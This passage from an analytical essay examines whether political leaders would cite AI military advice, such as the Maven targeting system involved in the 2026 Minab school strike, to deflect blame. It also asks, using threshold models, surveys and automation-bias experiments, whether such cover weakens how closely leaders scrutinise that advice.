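But the generals' advice to stay was not obviously right. Biden had inherited a 2020 agreement in which the Trump administration promised the Taliban that American forces would leave by May 2021. Breaking it could have restarted the war, and 2,500 troops might not have been enough to fight it. Milley himself testified that staying past the end of August would have meant fighting the Taliban again. He also told senators that a president does not have to take his generals' advice, and that he would be wrong to resign because Biden had rejected his.

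Biden also used advice to deflect blame. On 31 August he defended ending the evacuation that day by saying that his civilian and military advisers had unanimously recommended it. His opponents cited other advice about the withdrawal that he had overridden. In other speeches he said that "the buck stops with me", but he also blamed Trump's agreement and the Afghan leaders who had fled.

The political damage to Biden from overriding his generals is difficult to measure. In Gallup's polls his approval fell from 49 per cent in August to 43 per cent in September. Most of the drop came before the generals testified, so voters were probably reacting to the chaos in Kabul and the bombing. A president who had followed the generals and then lost troops in renewed fighting might have become just as unpopular. The State Department's review, published in 2023, criticised both the Trump and Biden administrations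 for giving too little senior attention to worst-case scenarios. No senior official lost their job at the time.

The testimony also shows how an override can become public. Biden could not control what the generals said under oath, and his denial gave their answers more force. Records of software recommendations could be even harder to dispute, if investigators can obtain them.

### Protection often delays blame

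In several of these cases, blaming others or relying on their advice seems to have gained politicians time. Collier left Ofqual eight days after the government dropped the algorithm, while Williamson stayed in office until September 2021. Morrison won an election during Robodebt, four years before Holmes reported her findings. Blair had been out of office for nine years when Chilcot reported. Meir, by contrast, lost office only days after an inquiry had praised her.

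Delaying blame can help a politician nearly as much as escaping it. Suppose a leader who wrongly overrides advice receives 12 units of blame at once. A leader who follows wrong advice also receives 12 units, but only 4 while in office and the other 8 after an inquiry ten years later. A leader who cares only about staying in office will count only the 4. In the threshold model, this leader follows any advice that seems more than 25 per cent likely to be right (4/(4 + 12)), even though following it doesn't reduce the total blame. Leaders who care about their place in history would count some of the later blame and so set a higher threshold.

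Who sets up an inquiry, and when, may matter as much as the excuse. Meir's government created the Agranat Commission and limited it to the days before the war and the first stage of the fighting. Blair's government created the Butler review. Both inquiries were gentle with ministers. Chilcot's inquiry began under Blair's successor and Holmes's under Morrison's opponents, and both were much harsher. This pattern fits Netanyahu's efforts to influence who would investigate him. But later inquiries also often have more documents and time, which may explain why they were harsher. Four inquiries are too few to separate the two explanations.

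The cases also suggest that advice protects a politician best when it is the only assessment available and comes from professionals whose job is to produce it. Dayan followed such advice and received the strongest official protection. Morrison had earlier been told something different, Blair had made the advice he received sound more certain than it was, and Johnson's government had set the main requirement for the algorithm he blamed. A government that buys a military AI system, decides what it should optimise and then blames it for a bad strike would be closer to Johnson's position than to Dayan's.

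### The failures that never became scandals

These cases are all famous, so they are a poor guide to how often blame-shifting works. If a minister blames an adviser and everybody accepts it, the story may disappear within a week, without a Royal Commission or any mention in what people write about blame decades later.

Studying only the scandals could badly distort estimates of how often blaming an adviser or an algorithm works. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose ministers use this excuse for 100 policy failures. In 80 cases it works and the public loses interest. The other 20 become scandals with official inquiries, and the minister escapes blame in only 5 of them. The excuse would then have worked in 25 per cent of the scandals but 85 per cent of all cases.

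The distortion can also go the other way. Politicians who try to blame an adviser and resign the next day may also leave little trace, because their departure ends the matter before any inquiry begins. Overrides that turn out well also attract less attention than disasters. We know about Meir's decision to call up all the reserves because a war broke out a few hours later. If no war had followed, the decision might now look like an expensive false alarm or be forgotten.

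A better study would include decisions that never became scandals. Researchers could take every major recommendation that a defence ministry received over several years, including those that led to nothing, and record whether ministers followed it, what happened, and who lost their job. Much of that material is secret. Civilian services such as exam grading and welfare payments would be easier to study, because governments make many similar decisions about them and publish more of the results. Until someone does this for military advice, the famous cases can show that blaming the advice sometimes works, but they can't show how often it does.

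## Would leaders use AI military advice as cover?

The military leaders in those cases took their advice from people. AI already affects decisions about war indirectly, by helping to collect and analyse intelligence. Between 2019 and 2021, for example, American special forces and Silicon Valley contractors built a model called Raven Sentry, which reportedly predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with 70 per cent accuracy. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, call a more direct role "imminent and inevitable". The claim that heads of government would use AI advice as cover is still a prediction.

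### When a leader treats the system as responsible

Toni Erskine, an international relations scholar at the Australian National University, warns of a "risk of misplaced responsibility". AI systems imitate deliberation so well that people may believe the systems have judgement and can bear responsibility for what they recommend. Erskine and her co-author Steven Miller fear that leaders who see a system this way will feel "off the moral hook" when it recommends a war. International law allows states to use force only in narrow cases, mainly self-defence. A leader who thinks the software has already settled whether a case qualifies may consider the question less carefully, and could break the rules while sincerely supporting them.

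Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, had already argued that people's views of machines' capacities, autonomy and moral status will affect how they handle practical problems in world politics. She and Miller think that software only mimics the capacities that responsibility requires. Their warning applies however good the software is, because nobody could put a system on trial for an illegal war, even if it predicted attacks better than any general.

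A leader who defers strategically may know who is responsible but expect other people to be more forgiving. The leader Erskine describes is mistaken about who is responsible, although Erskine and Miller allow that the mistake may be "wishful". Unlike a leader seeking cover, this leader would therefore follow the advice even if the advice were certain to stay secret.

Erskine's warning is an argument, and she and Miller did not measure how leaders feel or behave. The delegation experiments make it more plausible, since some people seem to use a delegate to ease their conscience. But many people do not accept that a machine can be blamed, and a leader who shares that view would not feel excused. *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025), a policy report from Erskine's research project, also covers automation bias, opaque algorithms and the displacement of human judgement.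 Any of these could cause a leader to follow bad advice even if the leader was not trying to avoid blame.

Erskine also worries that AI will give single, overly certain answers to questions that can't be answered that way, such as whether a war would do more harm than good. That would make the advice more useful as cover, because a leader can quote a threat rating of 87 per cent at a press conference more easily than a ten-page assessment in which three agencies disagree.

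### What a leader would have to expect

Leaders have no use for cover unless they expect blame. If they do, their incentive to defer to the AI depends on what the public is likely to learn about its advice. Leaders might be able to cite the advice after following it, and the public might find out if they overrode it.

Suppose either mistake brings 12 units of blame. Being able to cite the advice cuts the blame for wrongly following it to 4, and news of an override doubles the blame for wrongly overriding it to 24. The threshold model then gives these results:

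| Can the leader cite the advice? | Would an override become public? | The leader follows advice that seems more likely to be right than |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | 33% |
| Yes | No | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | 14% |

Either condition alone gives a leader an incentive to defer, so secrecy does not remove it if the leader thinks an override would leak.

Leaders have good reason to expect blame for a war that goes badly. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the fighting was still going on nine months later. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance have both acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's losses in the November midterm elections. But a leader who goes to war confident of a quick victory won't worry much about having an excuse. An American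 president in a second term also cannot run again, so voters can only punish the president's party. Leaders are most likely to want cover when they doubt the case for war and still have an election to face.

AI advice is harder to cite for military decisions than for bail or exam grades, because a warning of attack usually rests on secret intelligence, and publishing it could show an enemy what the system can detect. Leaders can often avoid this problem by releasing only part of the material, as Blair did with his dossier on Iraq. A president could publish the recommendation to strike but keep the system's error rate secret, and critics would be unable to check how reliable the advice was. The president may not need to publish anything if the audience that matters is a cabinet, a closed inquiry or a congressional committee with access to secrets.

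Overrides can become public even when a government wants to keep them secret. Software can log each recommendation and what the user did about it, and people who have seen such records sometimes talk to reporters. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence before an American strike hit an Iranian school. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets. The story came out a little over four months after the strike, while the official inquiry was still secret. A president who overrode a warning of attack could expect a similar leak if the attack came, but nobody would have much reason to leak the override if it didn't.

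### Orders to use more AI

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent an AI strategy to senior Pentagon leaders and the commanders of American forces around the world. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, titled the memo "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". It cites a presidential order that makes American dominance in AI national policy. The memo was one of three that day, and *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, says these memos and a speech by Hegseth set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed.

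Other department statements have the same emphasis. "We are pushing all of our chips in on artificial intelligence," Hegseth said, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Emil Michael, who leads research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) links this urgency to competition with China, which has increased fears that hesitation is itself a strategic liability. The paper also argues that much of the ethical anxiety about military AI is misplaced.

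An order to use AI could increase the blame for overriding its advice, especially for officers, even though the order doesn't require anyone to follow that advice. If an officer rejects the software's targets and the enemy escapes, superiors who have promised speed may see the officer as slow or as resisting the policy. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, go further and see the American push for AI as a change in who holds decision-making authority.

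The same policy makes AI a worse excuse for the president and the defence secretary. They have told the public that these systems will help win wars, so if they blamed one for a disaster, people would ask why they had promoted it so eagerly. The pressure to adopt AI therefore probably encourages deference more among officers than among political leaders.

### Why a leader might avoid this excuse

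Leaders want credit for military success, and they lose some of it if a machine seems to have made the decision. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, praised AI for helping "our leaders" to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He described the leaders as making the decisions with AI's help. That lets them take credit if the war goes well, but a leader who has talked this way for months can't easily claim after a defeat that the software was in charge.

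Using AI advice as an excuse could also make a leader look weak. Participants in the American judge experiments objected when a judge seemed to have let an algorithm do the judge's job. They might object more strongly if a president seemed to have let an algorithm decide whether to go to war, although no experiment has tested this.

A leader's government will usually have approved the system, as Johnson's government did with the grading algorithm, and may be expanding its use when something goes wrong. Hudson points out in Foreign Policy in Focus that the Pentagon made its main AI targeting platform a permanent programme in March 2026, while it was still investigating the strike on the Iranian school.

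Leaders who blame the company that made the software face other problems. Crootof (2026), a law professor, notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the US government protects its military contractors from product liability, so taxpayers and victims bear the cost of defects. The company may also have publicly warned the government. Crootof recounts how the AI company Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. If an autonomous weapon using Claude then failed, the warning would make it harder for officials to blame the model. A leader who inherited a system from a political rival who had ignored the warnings would have a much better excuse.

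Most leaders can also blame people instead of software. A president can publicly dismiss a general, as Israel's government parted with its generals after the 1973 war. Advice from software will usually reach a president through a human adviser, so a president who followed it could say "my generals recommended this" without mentioning the software. The generals would then have to explain why they had trusted it.

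### What the public thinks of military AI

People are less hostile to military AI than the debate about "killer robots" might suggest, though public unease could make AI a poor excuse. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five European Union countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses did not involve lethal force: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

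Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force got the least support in all nine countries. People otherwise distinguished little between the uses. Jungherr and colleagues call public opinion "conditionally permissive".

People who saw AI in general as beneficial were much more likely to support its military use, and so were people with hawkish views about military force. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous weapon. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to be less so. The researchers suggest that some of these people may see military AI as dangerous but necessary.

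These results give a leader a reason to word an excuse carefully, because the excuse that shifts the most responsibility to the machine is also the one most likely to cause outrage. Many people accept the use of AI described in "Our analysts used AI to assess the threat." Saying "The system made the decision" shifts more of the responsibility, but it describes a machine deciding to kill people, which is the use the public likes least.

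The survey had no question about advice on whether to start a war, which people may see differently from advice on targets. Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, a month before the war with Iran, so opinion may have changed since.

### Leaders who don't face voters

Even without free elections, autocrats can lose power after a failed war, often to people in their own army or ruling party. An autocrat may be able to show these insiders secret advice without publishing it. An autocrat who shares power with a group of generals might therefore want cover as much as an elected president does, and could find it easier to use.

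A more secure autocrat probably has less need to use AI advice as cover. A ruler who controls the newspapers, the archives and any inquiry can hide a decision to override the AI or deny that anything went wrong. Such a ruler can also imprison a general, who then has little chance to give another version of events.

Officials below the ruler may have the strongest incentive to defer. Suppose the ruler has personally endorsed a system, and an officer expects 2 units of punishment for a mistake made after following it but 18 for a mistake made after overriding it. By the threshold formula, the officer will follow any advice that seems more than 10 per cent likely to be right. The ruler then receives recommendations that nobody has dared to correct, and may sincerely trust them. This is reasoning from the model, because most experiments on blame took place in democracies. The nine-country survey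 suggests that people in China share the general dislike of fully autonomous weapons, although they may have answered less freely than people elsewhere.

### How a school in Minab became a target

The strike on the Iranian school lets us see whom political leaders blamed after a disaster that reportedly involved AI. The case concerns target selection, which Erskine and Miller separate from the decision to go to war. None of the accounts below describes an AI system advising Trump to attack Iran, or Trump choosing to hit this building.

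On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and a pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Other estimates reach 175 or more. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International cited by Air Force Times.

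American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets, and helps staff rank them and choose weapons. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in Iran. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

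The mistake seems to have begun with people. An American intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note about it, but nobody choosing targets saw it because the relevant computer systems were not connected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites the Los Angeles Times for this account. Seven years later, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

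Bloomberg described the next steps in September 2026, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary of the investigation, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day, and some Centcom staff trusted its recommendations too much. Preparing lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in preventing civilian deaths never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about their role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

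This account revises one from March. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign thought the site had probably come from a target list that people had compiled over decades. Albergotti concluded that the first speculation about AI had been wrong, and that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. Both accounts can be partly right. People supplied the false label, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people approved the recommendation without checking the label.

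Claude's role alongside Maven is less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reports that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

The Centcom staff may have believed Maven's recommendations or had too little time to test them, so their trust in it is not evidence of strategic deference. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target. None of these reports describes anyone approving the target while doubting it.

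### Whom the leaders blamed

On 7 March, Trump told reporters that Iran had struck the school, and he repeated the claim two days later, according to The Hill. Hegseth declined to blame Iran when asked about the strike on television on 8 March. He said "we're still investigating" and added that the United States never targets civilians, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. His office referred questions about AI's role to Centcom, which refused to comment because of the investigation. Hegseth also accused Iran of moving rocket launchers near schools, but WHYY noted that he did not connect this to the strike.

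On 11 March news organisations reported the military's preliminary finding that American forces had hit the school. The officials who described the finding spoke anonymously, as in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), and attributed the strike to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Trump said he was unaware of the finding.

It was the administration's critics who raised the question of AI's role. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had picked the school as a target and whether a person had checked the choice, according to Common Dreams. The headline of a September newsletter post hostile to the administration, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), went well beyond the evidence. The Pentagon had not publicly blamed AI, and the post relied on Bloomberg's sources, who had also described old intelligence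 and staff cuts.

People with military backgrounds tended to defend the software. The former officials Albergotti cited blamed human analysts. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was not a finding of the inquiry.

Under the theory of cover, we might expect the opposite, with officials blaming the machine and their critics blaming the officials. One reason this didn't happen is that Trump and Hegseth could not blame Maven for hitting the school without admitting that American forces had hit it. They had also spent months promoting military AI. And they may have thought the software was not the main cause, which would be consistent with the preliminary finding about outdated data.

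Following Maven's recommendations also did little to protect the Centcom staff from blame in the press. Bloomberg's sources described the staff's trust in the system as one of the causes of the disaster. The leaked account could be an attempt to shift blame, because anyone involved in an internal review may have colleagues or a department to protect.

The administration has mostly relied on delay. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that military leaders then held off for months on ordering the third stage, in which analysts examine the intelligence behind a target. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike.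 A letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026) on 13 July demanded the complete, unredacted investigation.

In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and by 26 November the Pentagon had still not published the findings. Officials could yet blame Maven when they publish them, so Minab shows only that AI was not the leaders' first excuse. Trump could also distance himself from a mistake about one building among more than a thousand targets. That would be much harder if a system had advised him to start the war and he had announced the decision himself.

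### The case against blaming the technology

Crootof argued in April that it would be "tempting to blame the technology" if investigators confirmed a role for AI. She thinks this would be a mistake, because the main fault lay in how the Pentagon chose its targets. AI can spread an error faster and make people more confident in it, but American forces were making similar errors without AI. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

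The Pentagon had also built safeguards against such errors and then removed them. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof writes that under Hegseth the Pentagon scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions. A US official told WHYY that cuts had reduced the Pentagon's civilian-harm office by 90 per cent and the equivalent staff at the Middle East command by two thirds. If Crootof is right, blaming Maven would protect the officials who made those cuts.

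In her view, keeping a person in charge of the final decision would not have been enough, because people tend to defer to machines. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof attributes this largely to automation bias, since the ship's combat system had displayed the airliner as a fighter jet and the crew accepted the label despite contradictory data. O'Connor says that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Investigators can attribute such an error to the machine or the crew, depending on which step they emphasise, so officials have some room to choose the explanation that suits them.

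Crootof also points out that officials can escape liability without involving AI. The law on war crimes generally requires someone to have acted wilfully, so officials can describe a disaster as an accident. She accepts that standard for criminal guilt, but wants separate ways to compensate victims and hold governments to account for accidents. Leaders have less need to blame software as long as they can use this excuse.

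Centcom has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An AI check might well have identified the school, which had its own website. The check also creates a new record that investigators can request. If civilians die in a strike, a commander who ordered it without the check, or against its result, will have to explain why, much as a lawyer in Eau Claire has to explain a missing COMPAS score.

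## Does cover make leaders question advice less?

Nobody who approved the strike on the school in Minab seems to have made the short internet search that could have prevented it. Haste or too much trust in Maven could explain this, but an official who expected protection from blame might also have skipped the search because they had little to gain from finding the mistake.

Scrutiny is the effort leaders put into testing a recommendation before acting on it, such as by asking about evidence, assumptions and alternatives. Cover could weaken scrutiny in three ways. Leaders who expect little blame for following bad advice gain less from discovering that it is bad. They may also feel that part of the decision belongs to the adviser, and take less care over it. Finally, the answers to hard questions may leave a record of doubts that critics can later use against the leaders who asked.

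Whether a leader follows advice reveals little about how closely they questioned it. A president can test every assumption behind a recommendation and then follow it, or reject it after reading only the first page. Most experiments on AI advice measure how often people agree with it, which doesn't show how closely they questioned it.

### What a check is worth

The threshold model also gives the value of checking the advice. Suppose the president would follow the advice to strike and thinks it 70 per cent likely to be right. If wrongly following it brings blame F, the president's expected blame is 0.3 × F. A check that revealed every error would let the president drop bad advice in time and avoid all of that blame. The check is therefore worth (1 − q) × F, where q is the president's estimate of the chance that the advice is right.

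Suppose the check has a downside of 2 units, because it takes time and annoys the generals who sent the advice. Without cover, F is 12, so the check is worth 3.6 and the president makes it. If cover reduces F to 4, the check is worth only 1.2 and the president skips it. The president starts out willing to follow the advice in both situations, but the advice contains an error in three cases out of ten, and the president would discover it only without cover.

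Leaders who care about the harm itself can still have reason to check advice when they have cover. If the president counts the harm from a mistake as 8 units on top of the blame, the check is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 without cover and 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 with it, so the president makes it either way. But few checks reveal every error. One that catches only half of them is worth 3 without cover and 1.8 with it. If a check must be worth at least 2 to justify making it, even a president who cares about the harm would skip this one when covered.

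A president who leans towards overriding the advice can also gain from a check, because it might show that the advice was right. That would save an expected q × O, where O is the blame for wrongly overriding. Without a check, the president picks whichever option carries less expected blame, so the check is worth the smaller of (1 − q) × F and q × O. With O at 12 and no concern for harm, the values are:

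| How likely the advice seems to be right | Value of a check without cover (F = 12) | Value of a check with cover (F = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.4 |

When checking has a cost of 2, a president without cover checks any advice that seems between 17 and 83 per cent likely to be right. With cover, the president checks only advice in the 17 to 50 per cent range. Advice that seems more likely wrong than right therefore gets as much scrutiny as before, but the president stops checking advice that looks probably right and could easily be wrong. Most warnings that reach a president may well be of this kind.

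Extra blame for overriding also makes a leader more willing to follow doubtful advice, but it widens the range of advice worth checking. If F stays at 12 and O triples to 36, that range grows to between 6 and 83 per cent, because both mistakes now bring heavy blame. So a leader who defers for fear of being blamed for overriding may still ask plenty of questions, while one who defers because following feels safe has less reason to.

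That changes if the president loses something by overriding the advice even when the override is right. Suppose the loss is 6 units. Discovering an error then saves the president only 12 − 6 = 6 units. If the advice is right 70 per cent of the time, the check is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 units, which is too little to justify it.

Accuracy also discourages checking. When a system seems 95 per cent likely to be right, a check is worth only 0.6 even without cover. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more over-reliance errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A leader could therefore stop questioning a good system for reasons unrelated to blame.

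### People who have to answer for their mistakes

Some people don't check advice even when checking takes almost no effort. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. Six times, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments.

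The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although the evidence against each one was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six. The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so a belief that it was infallible doesn't explain why they followed it.

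The students had little blame to fear, so a failure to check is not a sign that someone was seeking cover. The aid also helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

If cover reduces checking because leaders expect less blame for errors, then people should check more when they have to answer for their errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested part of this idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose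 aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. The accountable students may have checked the worse aid more carefully, but the experiment didn't measure checking.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly change how they performed. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

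This is the most direct evidence on scrutiny because it concerns checking itself, but it is only a correlation that the researchers found after the experiment. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. If feeling accountable does cause checking, a threat of blame may not make professionals who already hold themselves responsible check much more, so removing that threat with cover may do little harm.

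These are mostly old experiments with simple aids, which did not produce arguments for their recommendations as current software can. Participants were also answerable for mistakes in general, whereas a leader with cover is answerable for wrongly overriding advice and partly excused for wrongly following it. The managers who could avoid writing a justification by leaving a sales forecast unchanged were closer to that position. But the researchers measured how far managers moved the forecast, which doesn't distinguish managers who missed the flaw from those who found it and kept quiet.

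### Feeling less responsible, deciding much the same

In a pilot experiment, researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy asked 31 cadets how responsible they felt when a machine helped them (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023, *Fire! Do Not Fire!*). The cadets played drone operators watching a simple radar display. If they left an enemy alone, five allied soldiers would die, but if they attacked, other allies nearby might die instead.

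Cadets made some decisions without help. For others, the system gave them information about the enemy and the risk to allies, or recommended the option with the lowest expected losses. They rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely):

| Help from the system | Felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 94.1% |
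| Information | 72 | 92.6% |
| Recommendation | 59 | 95.8% |

Cadets felt less responsible when they received either information or a recommendation than when they had no help, but the difference between the two kinds of help was not statistically reliable. Neither kind reliably changed how often they attacked. They chose the option with the lowest losses slightly more often with a recommendation than with information alone, but not reliably more often than with no help.

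Salatino and colleagues also timed the answers. On the hard trials, where an attack could hit allies, cadets took an average of 4.6 seconds, and help from the system did not reliably change that time. Time is a rough measure of scrutiny, because a cadet who hesitates may not be examining anything. Still, if feeling less responsible had made the cadets careless, they would probably have answered faster. The task may also have been too easy to reveal much, since the researchers suspect the cadets could work out the expected losses themselves.

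The group's later experiment used more realistic scenarios, with civilians and infrastructure at risk as well as allies. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 36 cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without advice from an AI. Felt responsibility averaged 69 with the advice and 75 without it. Having only 4 seconds also lowered it, from 73 to 71. Salatino and colleagues report only one effect on decisions, which is that participants attacked more in some types of scenario than in others. They had expected time pressure to also change decisions, by making people rely more on the AI.

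Officers seem to feel somewhat less responsible when a machine advises them, but these small experiments provide little evidence that this changes their decisions. The officers still felt mostly responsible, and a leader whose sense of responsibility drops from 75 to 69 on such a scale may not question advice any less.

The feeling may matter more when people can choose whether to involve a machine. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people decided how much money to transfer to a recipient and could bring an AI system into the decision. Those who involved the AI transferred significantly less. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it, as were people with a stronger concern for others, who presumably had more guilt to avoid. But people may have attributed responsibility to the AI afterwards, to feel better about having used it. The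 experiment did not measure whether people examined what the AI proposed.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the fear behind this research. Some military ethicists expect soldiers to take less care if they can blame their technology when things go wrong. Others describe "moral buffering", in which a person lets a machine share a decision, often without realising it, to avoid guilt if the result is terrible. This protects their conscience but weakens their judgement, and over many decisions they might also lose the skill of thinking through a moral problem.

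Some evidence suggests that habits of this kind build up. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher reports that people relied more over time on AI tools that gave direct answers. When the tools later gave wrong guidance, these people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. If leaders respond the same way, a leader who skips checks that seem unnecessary may be less able to make them when they matter. In the model, each check would then catch fewer errors and so be worth even less.

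### When people can see for themselves

Dobos and colleagues then tested whether AI affected soldiers' decisions at all. They showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. In one set of films the stranger held either a rifle or a camera, and in the other either a gun or a phone. Each trainee controlled a simulated remote weapon and had to decide whether to shoot, under orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those produced by AI object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

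The labels did not significantly affect whether participants decided correctly. What the stranger was carrying mattered much more. In the first set, participants were considerably more likely to decide correctly when the stranger had a rifle rather than a camera. Dobos and colleagues had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. They also suggest that people trust their own eyes over unfamiliar software.

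Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point were also reluctant to change their minds. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 of them to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. After each initial answer, most cadets received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

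On the easier images, where participants could check the answer by looking, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. These percentages include many trials in which the AI's advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public when they counted only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still being tested, while the young civilians responded about equally to both.

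Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same rate as the public. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. It comes from 516 trials, about the number of easy trials in which cadets had AI advice of any kind. Many cadets may therefore have been counted as rejecting the advice when they had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

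By contrast, participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reversed their judgement in most cases when an AI agent disagreed with them, even though the researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children. In two experiments framed as drone warfare, they judged whether ambiguous images contained enemies or civilians. The agent then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could reverse their judgement before deciding whether to fire a missile.

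People may be more willing to resist a machine when they can see the answer for themselves, which would reconcile these results. The West Point cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, and the Australians could watch a man raise a rifle, but the drone images were deliberately unclear. This explanation is uncertain because the experiments also differed in other ways, including the participants' military training. If it is right, a president would be more likely to give way, because nobody in the president's office can look at a missile site and see whether the crews intend to fire. The president could question the advice only by asking other people for more information.

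More questioning also isn't always better. Kahn and colleagues write that the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. This conflicts with Crootof's account, in which the crew accepted a wrong label.

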